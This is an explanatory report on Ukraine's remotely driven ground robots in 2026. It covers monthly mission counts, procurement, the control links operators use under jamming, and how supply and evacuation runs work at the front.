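# Ukraine's ground robots at the front in 2026: supply, evacuation, fire support and remote control

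## Why the front needed ground robots and how many were used

An unmanned ground vehicle, or ground robot, is a wheeled or tracked machine that drives with no crew aboard. Ukrainians call it an NRK, from the words for "ground robotic complex". An operator steers it remotely over a link that carries commands to the robot and video back. Such machines were rare in the first years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By October 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry was counting more than 31,000 robot missions a month at the front, most of them carrying supplies or wounded soldiers.

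### Kinds of ground robot

One chassis often does several jobs, so it makes more sense to sort the robots by job than by design. Cargo robots are the most common. One of them, the TERMIT, carries up to 300 kilograms of supplies or wounded personnel, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026). Evacuation robots are often cargo robots carrying wounded people instead of supplies. The Ravlyk, a Ukrainian model mentioned in Asia Times (2026), does both jobs. Armed robots carry a machine gun or grenade launcher on a remote weapon station, a motorised mount with cameras that lets the operator aim and fire from elsewhere. The Droid TW 12.7 is named after the calibre of its 12.7-millimetre (.50-calibre) machine gun.

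A one-way attack robot, which soldiers often call a kamikaze robot, drives explosives to a target and blows up there. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, from November 2026, cites Russian sources who described several in a group of 28 Ukrainian robots near the town of Lyman. Engineering robots lay mines, clear them or put up obstacles. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives the Dwarf Miner, a minelayer, as an example.

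Ground robots in use in the Kharkiv region can carry loads of 200 to 700 kilograms, according to *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026), a report from the region for the German broadcaster DW. The TERMIT's capacity is near the bottom of that range.

### The kill zone

Earlier in the war, a Ukrainian brigade supplied its positions, rotated its troops and collected its wounded by road. Farrell (2026) writes in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Russian FPV drones, small attack aircraft that a pilot flies through an onboard camera, ended this practice. These drones are now so numerous that ordinary vehicles can no longer make such trips near the front.

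The kill zone is the belt on both sides of the front line where reconnaissance drones watch the ground constantly and FPV drones or artillery soon strike anything that moves. In May 2026, UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone* described it as wider than the old "grey zone" between opposing positions and said that in some sectors reaching the front line could be more dangerous than holding it.

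Radio jamming used to give vehicles some protection by cutting drones off from their pilots, but it does not work against FPV drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which have no radio link. The Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian think tank, described fibre-optic drones being used to hunt anything that came near the front. Units had lost so many vehicles on supply and evacuation runs that they were short of pick-up trucks. Pick-ups are still used further back, and in 2026 the Defence Procurement Agency set out to buy 5,000 of them, which it called the largest competitive vehicle purchase in the history of Ukrainian state procurement, according to РБК-Україна's *Тактичні ракети, літаки та 5 000 пікапів* (2026).

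According to a 2025 figure from the Lowy Institute, the zone had grown within a year from a few kilometres deep to a maximum of 15 to 20. There are good descriptions of the zone in 2026 but no comparable measurement. In March Indyukhova watched soldiers on the Kupiansk front hurry to load supply robots at midnight because Russian combat drones were circling five kilometres away. A battalion commander of the Khartiia Brigade, known as "Thunder", told her that trenches no longer protect anyone and that the infantry of both armies is digging tunnels. His drone crews look for signs of a hideout, such as rubbish in an abandoned street, fresh earth in a garden or a small pile of wood in a yard, and send attack drones when they find one. He said the Russians do the same.

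Borys Drozhak, co-founder of the robot maker RoverTech, told UNITED24 Media that "no one can serve in the kill zone", whether on foot, in a tank or on a motorcycle. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and soldiers do still hold positions inside the zone, but his account of vehicles agrees with Farrell's and the Lowy Institute's. Robots have nobody on board, but they are not safe there either. A soldier of the 3rd Assault Brigade told Asia Times that as soon as a robot rolls out to the front line, every Russian FPV drone goes for it.

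### The shortage of infantry

Ukraine also has too few infantrymen, while Russia has far more people to draw on. Supplying a position on foot takes soldiers who could be holding one. Vasyl Korenovskyi, a veteran and a director at RoverTech, told UNITED24 Media that moving 500 kilograms can take up to ten soldiers carrying 40 to 50 kilograms each, while one robot can carry the whole load and make several trips in a night. He added that a wounded soldier may need a medic and two stretcher-bearers, which puts three more people at risk.

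These are a manufacturer's calculations, and they leave out the team of soldiers that, according to the Lowy Institute, each mission typically needed for supervision and support. On that evidence, a robot saves fewer soldiers' hours than Korenovskyi's comparison suggests. It mainly moves soldiers' work away from the most dangerous ground.

The officials who promote the robots talk more about saving lives than about unfilled posts, and they give no figure for the shortage of soldiers, but their aims reflect it. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department of Brave1, the state's platform for defence innovation, told Asia Times that the goal was to "replace an infantryman on the front line with drones, as much as possible". The commander of the 3rd Army Corps has said that robots could eventually replace up to a third of the soldiers at the front. At the end of November 2026, Укрінформ's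 *Наземні роботизовані комплекси можуть перебирати на себе дедалі більше функцій піхоти* reported that soldiers expected robots to take over more and more of the infantry's work in defence, attack and engineering.

### Before 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, told manufacturers in April 2026 that Ukraine had essentially no ground-robot industry when the full-scale war began, according to the Jerusalem Post (2026). By December 2024 Ukrainian forces had carried out the first documented attack by robots alone, and in 2025 the country's leaders hoped to have at least 15,000 robots deployed by the end of the year. Asia Times cites a joint estimate by the KSE Institute, Brave1 and Defense Builder that the market grew 488% in 2025. But routine use came late, and only 67 units were using ground robots in November 2025. TechUkraine's *Ukraine's Frontline Goes Autonomous* (2026) quotes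 Fedorov as saying in early 2026 that evacuating a casualty by robot had been "an isolated event" half a year before.

### Missions by month

The Defence Ministry publishes a monthly count of robot missions. *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), from the national news agency Укрінформ, gives the counts for January to October 2026. The changes in the right-hand column are calculated from these counts.

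| Month, 2026 | Missions | Change on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | – |
| February | 7,960 | +449 |
| March | 9,072 | +1,112 |
| April | 11,028 | +1,956 |
| May | 14,059 | +3,031 |
| June | 16,663 | +2,604 |
| July | 19,935 | +3,272 |
| August | 25,136 | +5,201 |
| September | 28,491 | +3,355 |
| October | 31,398 | +2,907 |

The army ran 171,253 ground robot missions from January through October, rising from about 240 a day in January to just over 1,000 in October. The count rose every month, but monthly growth slowed from 26% in August to 10% in October, though two months are too few to show a plateau.

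Earlier reports give almost the same figures. In September, UNITED24 Media reported 25,143 missions for August and 111,377 for the year so far, which it rounded up to 112,000. The June figure was 16,676 in a July headline from the same outlet, 16,664 in September and 16,663 in November. The corrections are all small and downward, which would fit a later check that removed a few entries.

Part of the growth came from more units using ground robots. Their number rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, according to Defence Ministry figures cited by UNITED24 Media. By November 2026, almost every Ukrainian brigade had a robot company or battalion, according to Farrell. The 7th Corps of the Air Assault Forces had completed more than 8,000 successful missions in 2026 by early November, according to Укрінформ's *У 7-му корпусі ДШВ за рік виконали понад 8 тисяч місій* (2026). That is roughly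 one-twentieth of the national total.

### What a mission measures

A mission is counted when a unit records it in Delta, the army's battlefield-awareness software, and Brave1's specialists verify it. The unit then earns "e-points", which it can spend on drones, jamming equipment or more ground robots in an online military shop, according to 24 Канал's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026). The figures therefore don't depend only on brigades' own reports, but all the checking happens within the Ukrainian state.

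It is unclear whether the ministry's totals include any of the work done by armed robots. The ministry describes the missions it counts as logistics and evacuation, but TechUkraine, reporting the January figure, called them "combat and logistical missions". In either case, most of the missions are supply runs.

Farrell writes that units log each *successful* mission, so the monthly totals count completed runs but not attempts, and nobody can work out a failure rate from them. On the night of Indyukhova's visit, for example, a supply robot nicknamed "Dream" stopped halfway to its destination because the crew had sighted a Russian drone. About an hour later a drone hit the robot and the cargo caught fire. The night's other deliveries arrived, and a tally of successes would include only those. The totals also don't show the weight delivered, the distance covered or the number of wounded brought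 back.

The points also give units a reason to log every run. Verification guards against invented missions, but better record-keeping could still explain some of the rise, particularly among units new to the system.

In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that robots had completed over 22,000 missions in three months. "In other words, lives were saved more than 22,000 times," the Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying. The number of missions is consistent with the ministry's series, but it does not follow that each one saved a life, because a soldier sent in the robot's place would have been in danger but would usually have come back.

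### Contracted, delivered and in use

In April 2026, Zelensky ordered the military to field at least 50,000 ground robots during the year, and the Defence Ministry planned to sign contracts for 25,000 in the first half, twice as many as in all of 2025. Fedorov said the Defence Procurement Agency had already signed 19 contracts worth 11 billion hryvnias, about $250 million. His longer-term goal was for robots to carry out all front-line logistics. The comparison with 2025 implies contracts for about 12,500 robots that year, fewer than the 15,000 the leadership had wanted deployed by the end of 2025, though units had other ways to get robots.

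The ministry fell somewhat short of its half-year plan. 24 Канал's *Понад 16 600 місій за червень* (2026) reported on 10 July that just over 22,000 robots were under contract. Delo.ua's *Закупівлі зросли майже вдвічі* (2026) gave the same figure on 20 July and called it almost double the 2025 total. In November, UNITED24 Media, citing the American outlet Defense One, still gave more than 22,000 for the first seven months, a little under half of the president's 50,000. Shmyryov expected the year's total, including robots that brigades buy directly, to pass 50,000.

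Buying ground robots has become easier for military units. In February the procurement agency added seven models from six manufacturers to DOT-Chain Defence, its online marketplace, and by October more than 500 units could order there. In August the agency opened its first tender for ground robots built to specifications set by the ministry. The tender covers logistics and strike robots, and no maker can win more than half of any class, according to *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* (Mukhina, 2026). Fedorov had counted more than 280 companies in the field in April, so there are many potential bidders.

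Deliveries are much harder to establish. Fedorov had said that the contracted robots would reach the front gradually. On 21 July the government newspaper Урядовий кур'єр announced in *Тисячі роботизованих комплексів уже в підрозділах* (2026) that thousands were already with units, but "thousands" could mean 3,000 or 15,000. The marketplace's delivery figure does not help, because the 1.4 million items it had supplied by October include aerial drones, jammers and ammunition as well as robots.

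The mission count does not show how many robots are in working order on a given day. A thousand robots making one run a day could have completed October's total, as could fewer robots making several trips a night. Losses constantly reduce the number of working robots. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of military drones, told Defense One that Ukraine wants robots that are "not very expensive" and easy to replace, so many of the robots under contract will replace wrecked ones rather than enlarge the fleet.

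Estimates of the army's needs far exceed the orders so far. After his dismissal as defense minister, Fedorov announced a project called "Army of Robots" and said tens of thousands of machines were needed, at a target price of $10,000 each (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*). Yuliia Trybushna of the manufacturer NUMO Robotics told Asia Times that replacing the soldiers in most front-line positions would take roughly 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year.

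## How an operator drives a robot from a distance

Most of Ukraine's ground robots have a driver, who sits some kilometres away and steers by video. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, notes that the driver needs a constant link to the vehicle. In November 2026, Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* reported that a robot had followed a previously scanned route for almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, though the crew still watched for mines and Russian drones.

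### One trip to the front

*Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*, by the journalist David Kirichenko for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, follows a night supply run by the 92nd Assault Brigade near Kharkiv. Soldiers pack the robots into a trailer, and Ruslan takes them towards the front by van, carrying a shotgun in case a drone finds him. Once a robot is on the ground, Vitalik drives it remotely, with Serhii as his co-pilot and navigator. The robot reaches the front line in less than an hour, soldiers hurry out of a dugout to collect the supplies, and it drives back. The company commander, Eugene, said the unit never sends people within five kilometres of the front if a robot can do the job.

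When the driver moves the controls, a link carries the command to the robot, where electronics turn the motors. A computer on the robot compresses video from its cameras and sends it back over the link to the driver's screen, and the driver uses the picture to correct the steering. Each command is only a few numbers, so video makes up nearly all of the traffic, and a weakening link tends to spoil the picture before it stops the steering.

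Flat video hides depth on any robot, even when the picture is good. A low camera makes this worse because a ditch may not show until the robot is almost in it. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, recalls taking nearly forty minutes to edge a Talon, an older American robot, down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. None of its four cameras gave a clear view of what the tracks were about to hit. Every few metres Rivero stopped and switched between the grainy feeds to try to work out the shape of the ground.

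Ukrainian crews use aerial drones to see what the robot's own camera misses. Russian jamming often knocks out GPS, Eugene told CEPA, so his operators find their way using video from a nearby Mavic, a small camera drone. At night they look for trees, towers and roads. "It's like orienteering," he said. A navigator can follow the route on the aerial video while the driver watches the ground in front of the wheels. The drone can also show a crater or a fallen power line before the robot's camera does, and may reveal an approaching attacker in time for the driver to stop or look for cover. But it needs its own pilot and radio link, and Russian forces can jam that link too.

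### NC13 and its command post

NC13, a strike-robot unit of the 3rd Army Corps, is one of the best documented. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych ("Makar"), described its history to Tucha (2026) in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. He was a driver-medic and then an assault soldier until his battalion commander moved him to ground robots around May 2024. His team worked on supply and evacuation until the summer of 2025, then switched entirely to strike missions, beginning with a 45-day defence of a position and an assault by robots. After those two operations, the corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, ordered the platoon to become a separate unit. The corps announced it as a company on 2 September 2025, according to NV's *Third Army Corps forms assault robot company* (2025). NC13 grew out of the 3rd Assault Brigade, where another unit, NOVA, now handles supply and evacuation.

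NC13 says it carried out more than 60 assault and special operations in nine months, as well as 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines. It also says it has saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych said this is the number of people the robots replaced on strike missions. Destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, he explained, and the unit sent two explosive robots instead. Like Zelensky's figure of 22,000, the 6,000 may include soldiers who would have survived if they had gone.

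*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, published by The Jerusalem Post in September 2026, describes a visit by Reuters journalists to NC13 in the Kharkiv region. Robot operators worked in a grey command centre that felt to the reporters like a gaming club. They held controllers and watched black-and-white video from the battlefield while firing a robot's machine gun into a line of trees, so the same team in this room handles both the driving and the weapon. The operators talk to each other over Discord, a chat and voice service popular with video-game players.

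The deputy commander, a 23-year-old former bartender known as "Bar", said the unit runs operations almost every day. In one of them, a robot with a machine gun pinned down attacking Russian troops while drones hit them from above. Ground operators and drone pilots have to keep talking during such an operation, or the robot may drive into the drones' target area. Elsewhere, a 44-year-old mechanic known as "Chimera" prepares four-wheeled robots called Hyenas in a cramped workshop near the front.

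Most Ukrainian crews carry cargo with unarmed robots, so NC13 is not typical, but the basic arrangement is common. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine captured Russian position with robots alone in 2026* reported that when the Defence Ministry approved the Tanchik Droid 12.7, an armed robot, it also described operators working from a shelter over a secure channel.

### What delay does to driving

Video takes time to reach the operator, and commands take time to get back to the robot. At 10 km/h a robot moves about 2.8 metres a second. If the two delays add up to half a second, the robot travels about 1.4 metres before even an instant reaction can affect it. If the operator takes another half-second to notice a hole and move the controls, the robot travels about 2.8 metres before it responds.

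Half a second is an example rather than a measurement from the front, but 10 km/h is a realistic speed. Andriy Dovbenko, who heads the Ukrainian Tech Exchange network, told Pultarova (*SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*) that this is roughly the limit for robots driven over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. So many terminals share the satellites near the front that one on a robot may get as little as 10 megabits per second. The video is then poor, so the driver has to go slowly. At 10 km/h, crossing a 20-kilometre danger zone takes two hours.

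Dovbenko would like robots to reach at least 20 km/h, which would halve the time they spend exposed to Russian drones. It would also double the distance they travel during any delay, from 1.4 metres to 2.8 in the first example, so a faster motor is not much use without a better link. There is no standard national system. Eugene said the 92nd Brigade has written its own software to reduce the delay, partly because the government's version is proprietary and slow to obtain.

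### Why the ground is harder than the air

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash", became an adviser to the defence minister in January 2026. In May he told the military news outlet ArmyInform that communication was the most important and most difficult problem with ground robots. "Any workshop can make a chassis, a body, engines," he said, according to Censor.NET's *Development of unmanned ground vehicles hampered by communications*. It is harder to make a link that reaches far and withstands jamming. He said a ground robot's effective control range is much shorter than an aerial drone's because terrain and obstacles get in the way. Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* lists buildings and tree lines among the obstacles he meant. He expected the large-scale use of ground robots to remain limited until developers solved the communication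 problem.

The radio signals that carry video travel more or less in straight lines, so the curve of the earth limits their range even where nothing stands in the way. On perfectly flat ground, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 3.6 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. That gives 3.6 kilometres for an antenna one metre up, about 11 for one on a modest ten-metre mast, and about 44 for one at 150 metres. On real ground, a low rise or a row of houses can hide a robot that is only a few hundred metres away, while a drone above the same spot stays in view.

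Rivero's team in Afghanistan lost contact most often when its robot went behind a building or into a ditch, and this was the most common reason its missions failed. In www1.ru's *Mesh Network Vulnerability for "Geran" Drones Revealed After Starlink Shutdown* (2026), Russian military observer Vlad Shlepchenko said that modems that pass signals from one drone to another work well in the air, where there are no buildings or ruins in the way, but are much less effective on the ground. The two sides have the same problem, and neither has much reason to exaggerate it.

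A wood or a ruined street may hide a ground robot from Russian drones but also cut its connection to the driver. Eugene's team cannot get its robots into some forested areas, so soldiers carry the supplies by hand for the last stretch.

### The links in use

Direct radio is the simplest link. Burukin, a relay equipment developer quoted by Pultarova, put its range between two points on the ground at just a couple of kilometres. Direct radio does not depend on an outside company, but it is easy to jam. Rivero adds that Ukrainian operators have trouble with both Russian and Ukrainian jamming.

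A relay extends the range by receiving the signal and sending it on. Burukin and his colleagues put one on a drone that rises 150 metres on a tether, which he said extends the range to more than 40 kilometres. That is close to the 44-kilometre horizon from that height, so the figure is for open country in good conditions, and it comes from someone who makes the equipment. Eugene, whose unit uses relays, gave lower ranges, typically about 7 kilometres, or 30 with a small aircraft carrying a transmitter. His robots used a mesh network, in which each radio passes on traffic for the others. The unit sometimes sends a separate robot ahead as a relay, carrying a mesh radio or a Starlink terminal.

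An aircraft used as a radio relay can be shot down. Khomenko reports in *Ukraine Unveils New Battlefield Internet That Keeps Ground Robots Online* that the Ukrainian company Bravo Dynamics says its Phantom 3.0 network for ground robots uses only radios on the ground and still works under jamming. The network would have to overcome the obstacles that Beskrestnov and Shlepchenko describe, presumably by using many radios placed close together.

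Starlink's satellites are overhead, so the horizon does not block the signal. The distance between operator and robot hardly matters as long as both have a connection. In *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026), Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, credits Starlink with making combat by ground robots possible. He says the terminals keep a link for far longer than ordinary radio and switch quickly between high frequencies, though they are "not impervious" to jamming.

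Eugene is less impressed with Starlink. He said a terminal uses GPS to locate itself and find its satellites, so heavy GPS jamming can cut the connection completely. That fits with Tollast's account if Russian jammers can disrupt the terminal's positioning more easily than the satellite signal itself. A Latvian soldier told Developments Today that the Starlink connection on a robot called the Natrix quickly gets worse or fails under dense foliage, which is one reason the robot also carries two radios (*Autonomy still depends on connectivity*). Rain and the shaking of a robot on rough ground also cause problems, according to Pultarova.

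Some crews use the mobile phone network to control their robots. Euromaidan Press' *From trenches to dugouts, Ukraine’s advanced UGVs execute missions* describes engineers refitting robots for digital control over Starlink or LTE, the 4G mobile standard, to get round Russian jamming. LTE needs a working phone mast within range, and the most exposed positions often have no coverage.

Fibre-optic cable is the only link that jamming cannot affect. However, the robot can go only as far as its cable allows, and RAND notes that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. Vehicles that follow the robot can also damage the cable. In May 2025, Ukrinform's *Role of ground drones in combat missions set to increase* reported that, according to Beskrestnov, manufacturers were already looking at fibre for ground robots. The 92nd Brigade now uses it where the terrain is suitable.

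The table compares these links, using the ranges given above. Its entries on delay are based on how each link works, because the crews' accounts don't include measurements.

| Link | Range on the ground | Delay | Exposure to jamming | Dependence on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | About 2 km, less behind obstacles | Short | High | None |
| Mesh radios on the ground | About 7 km | Rises with each relay | High, but traffic can go round a lost radio | None |
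| Relay on a drone or aircraft | 30 to 40 km | Short | Moderate; the aircraft is also a target | None |
| Starlink | Almost unlimited under open sky | Usually short, long when the signal drops | Lower than radio, but GPS jamming can cut it | SpaceX |
| Mobile network | Wherever there is coverage | Varies with traffic | Moderate | Phone companies and their masts |
| Fibre-optic cable | Length of the cable | Shortest and steadiest | None | None |

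No connection type in the table is good on every measure, so crews combine them. The robot on the 92nd Brigade's supply run had 16 connection points and could switch automatically to whichever was working best. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* similarly concludes that, across the front, Starlink seems to have improved connections but crews still need backup radios and airborne relays.

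### Dependence on SpaceX

SpaceX blocked the Russian military's use of Starlink terminals in February 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* reports that Russian soldiers then could not operate their ground robots from a distance and had to steer them with handheld consoles, with infantry close by. The report comes from ArmyInform, which is on the Ukrainian side, but it fits the short range of direct radio. An operator who has to walk near the robot is exposed to much the same drones as the soldier it was meant to replace.

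In October, SpaceX introduced a speed restriction on the Starshield terminals, its government version of Starlink, that Ukrainian drones were using. Connections began to fail above about 160 km/h, and some operators later reported losing them at 60 to 70 km/h, according to Marszałkowski (2026) in *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX*. The restriction lasted ten days, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*, and disrupted aerial missions. A ground robot moving at 10 km/h was well below either limit, but SpaceX can also cut off slow terminals, which would leave the robots with only their other links.

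NV's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry contacts U.S., SpaceX and NATO partners over Starlink restrictions* (2026) quoted a Defence Ministry source as saying, while the restriction was in force, that the forces were checking and using backup channels. At the end of October Beskrestnov, by then a freelance adviser to the president, said Ukraine was looking for alternatives and named Amazon's satellites and the European OneWeb network. Ukrinform's *Україна шукає альтернативу Starlink* (2026) also quotes him as saying that a complete Starlink shutdown would not affect the command of troops, because other channels already exist. Voice and text can be enough for command, but steering a robot takes live video. Dovbenko doubts that anyone could produce an alternative to Starlink at the scale Ukraine needs.

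Russia may be able to interrupt Starlink without SpaceX's help. Tollast told Noone that Russia is working with China on ways to block the service that don't require the expensive, truck-sized jammers that Ukrainian drones have repeatedly destroyed.

### When the link fails

A robot that loses its link either stops or goes out of control, Beskrestnov said, and in both cases it drops out of the mission. Even a short break in the link can be enough to cause this. A stationary robot in the kill zone is an easy target. The supply robot that Indyukhova saw stop on the Kupiansk front in March was hit about an hour later.

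When the connection drops, the operator first waits for the signal to return or switches to another link. Eugene once acted as navigator for a unit that relied on Starlink alone, guiding a robot carrying a wounded soldier across 1.7 kilometres of hostile ground. He said the connection dropped every five metres, which if taken literally means about 340 interruptions. The trip took two and a half hours, while a robot moving steadily at 10 km/h would have needed about ten minutes. The robot arrived, which Eugene put down to luck. "If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail," he said. That figure is one officer's guess, but it helps explain why his own unit gives its robots so many ways to connect.

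If a robot is stranded, the crew may send another robot to fetch it, a job soldiers used to do. Engineers of the 92nd Brigade welded a hook to a TERMIT and named it "Mr. Hook". On the night of the supply run, the crew was driving the delivery robot home when it spotted one of its broken-down robots on the road. The broken-down robot weighed about 120 kilograms, or nearly 270 with its load. After several attempts the driver caught it with the hook, and both robots got back to the van.

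A robot can also stop while its link is working. Eugene said debris or an electric cable caught in the tracks will stop one, as will old power lines lying around abandoned villages. The crew at the command post may see only that the robot has stopped moving, and must then decide whether it is worth risking a second one. Some units used to abandon robots over minor faults because they had neither spare parts nor trained technicians, Beskrestnov said in dev.ua's *We want robots to take the first blow*.

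## Carrying supplies and building obstacles

In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation runs and 2% are combat, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). Trucks still bring supplies to distribution points in the rear. Beyond those points, soldiers used to move each load onto a pick-up, then onto an all-terrain vehicle or motorcycle, and finally onto their own backs. Each transfer made the loads smaller and gave Russian reconnaissance another pattern to notice. Robots now take over at the last point ordinary vehicles can reach at tolerable risk.

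### A supply run, step by step

Viktor Pavlov ("Stark"), an officer in the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot battalion, compared the system for ordering robot runs to Glovo, a food-delivery app, in an interview with Koval (2026), *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War*. The unit's software processes and schedules orders as they come in. Units can also plan their runs in Delta, which later records them as missions, according to *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026).

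Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows one winter supply run by the Khartiia Brigade. In the evening, workshop mechanics put a wheeled robot called a Tarhan on a trailer and taped a tarpaulin over it. After an hour's drive, the pick-up towing it stopped for "Demon", a battery's chief sergeant, who used to take supplies forward himself. Soldiers loaded nearly 200 kilograms of food and ammunition, plus packs of water, energy drinks and cigarettes. Then they put on helmets and body armour because the launch site was within reach of Russian drones.

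They worked fast there. Demon called the operator, "Hornet", who was dozens of kilometres away, and waved at the robot's camera. A minute later the Tarhan rolled off the trailer and slid down a muddy track. Hornet drove it through the dark at about 8 km/h, over snow and ice, and later watched on his screen as soldiers at the position collected the supplies.

Vehicles are harder to hide at night than they used to be. Yurii Poritskyi, who runs the robot maker DevDroid, said in NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives* (2026) that Russian thermal cameras can spot a pick-up from kilometres away. A small robot on a cratered road is harder to see. Sofia Menichuk, who commands a casualty treatment point in the 3rd Assault Brigade, told Kyiv Post that robots also raise less dust than cars, make less noise and are easier to cover with branches or thermal cloaks.

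The route matters as much as the timing. Russian drones drop mines on the access roads and wait beside them in ambush, according to Militarnyi's *Some Ukrainian Brigades Already Transferred Frontline Logistics to Drones*. Using the same road night after night makes such attacks easier. In the city of Kostiantynivka, robots became the main way to supply the garrison, and they used the roads along the Kryvyi Torets river so often that Russian FPV pilots began hunting them there. An analyst known as Moklasen counted at least 50 wrecked robots on those roads, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia starved Pokrovsk into submission. Kostiantynivka’s robots are blocking the encore*.

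Mud alone can stop a robot. A Kyiv Post reporter watched operators struggle with a tracked robot that had caught on something on a dirt road beside a wood. They got the robot moving again, though they could not tell from their screens what had stopped it. An officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions, drones and rough ground stop four out of five robots from arriving.

Menichuk said a robot can usually drive right up to the entrance of a position, while a pick-up might have to stop dozens of metres away. Someone still has to come out and unload the robot. If one person carries 20 kilograms at a time, unloading 200 kilograms takes ten loads, and the robot stands still throughout.

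Robots also bring back damaged drones and the bodies of soldiers. Khartiia uses its robots to retrieve drones, according to *We Joined a Secret Ukrainian Robot Mission to the Front Line* (Zakharchenko, 2026). In Ukrinform's *Frontline “Couriers”*, Zakhar ("Pastor"), who commands a ground-robot company in the 95th Air Assault Brigade, described a mission to recover bodies. After Russian drones repeatedly disrupted soldiers' attempts to retrieve their dead comrades, the company sent a RATEL N robot. It was damaged on the way but brought the bodies back.

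Some trips are only to retrieve another robot. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian troops show evacuation of damaged ground robots from outskirts of Pokrovsk* describes how the 25th Airborne Brigade recovers machines that broke down or were hit before reaching their destination near Pokrovsk.

### What the robots carry, and how far

Militarnyi lists weapons, ammunition, fuel, drone batteries, food and blood for transfusion among the cargo. Bidochko adds generators and building materials, which units need more of as drones force them to scatter and dig in. Poritskyi said robots also take FPV drones to crews who may be 10 kilometres behind the front, because driving a pick-up even that close is now unthinkable. Khartiia's robots also deliver parcels from soldiers' families.

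Several newer cargo models have similar payloads. The Defence Ministry approved the Bizon-L for use in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). Air3F has started serial production of its VARKHAN, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s Air3F begins production of VARKHAN logistics robot*. Temerland's Gnom L2, which has no autonomous mode, was still in field trials in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine’s new robot mule can haul 210kg across rough ground*, and may never reach the front.

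| Model | Payload | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERMIT | 300 kg | – | UNITED24 Media |
| Bizon-L | 300 kg | 50 km | Military Times |
| VARKHAN | 300 kg at most | 40 km | Defence Blog |
| Gnom L2 | 210 kg | 50 km | TechRadar |
| Tarhan | Nearly 200 kg on the run described above | – | Frontliner |

A robot has to return on the same charge, so one with a range of 50 kilometres can reach a position at most 25 kilometres away, and less in deep mud or with a heavy load. In January 2026 Poritskyi predicted that the kill zone would be 50 kilometres deep by the end of the year. He said robots would then need hybrid engines instead of batteries alone, and a range of 100 kilometres, which is far more than any range in the table.

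Crews often load the robots with less than the maximum. Poritskyi put a typical delivery at 150 to 200 kilograms, half to two-thirds of what the larger models can carry. The 3rd Assault Brigade also gave 200 kilograms as its upper figure in Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade revolutionizes logistics* (2025), compared with an average of 20 kilograms for a person on foot.

Heavy aerial drones also carry supplies, but in much smaller loads. During fighting around Kupiansk, the "Achilles" drone regiment flew 689 sorties and delivered 9 tonnes, according to ArmyInform's *The kill zone has expanded — the sky has taken over logistics* (2026). That is about 13 kilograms a flight, so one robot carrying 200 kilograms replaces about 15 flights. But the drones are far quicker. "Lynx", a drone commander in the 95th Brigade, told Ukrinform that supplies arrive by air in 10 to 15 minutes, and that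 his crews once dropped jars of still-warm broth to cold infantrymen. Bidochko writes that some of the most forward positions get almost all their food, water and ammunition by air.

Many brigades use both methods, and Ukrainians often call both kinds of machine "drones". Some of the tonnages and percentages that officers give for "drones" therefore include cargo that ground robots did not carry.

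### Checking the tonnages

The 3rd Assault Brigade moved more than 200 tonnes by ground robot in one month, according to the Lowy Institute. That is 1,000 loads of 200 kilograms, or about 33 a day. If each load were 150 kilograms, it would be about 44 a day.

The Lowy Institute also cites a soldier who said his unit had used one Termit for 18 trips in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip. If it travelled at the Tarhan's 8 km/h, the Termit would have covered about 39 kilometres per trip, or almost 20 each way. At 18 trips a month per robot, the 3rd Assault Brigade would need about 56 robots to carry 1,000 loads. Its robot unit had "several dozen" when Kyiv Post visited in November 2025. The 200 tonnes are therefore believable, provided that crews kept most of the robots running and loaded them properly.

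Other figures for the same brigade are harder to reconcile. Bidochko gives 30 tonnes for January 2025 and 300 tonnes a month a year later. Carrying 300 tonnes would take 1,500 loads of 200 kilograms, equal to a fifth of all the robot missions the ministry counted in January 2026. That is a large share for one brigade, but this one came first in the ministry's March ranking of units by points earned for robot missions.

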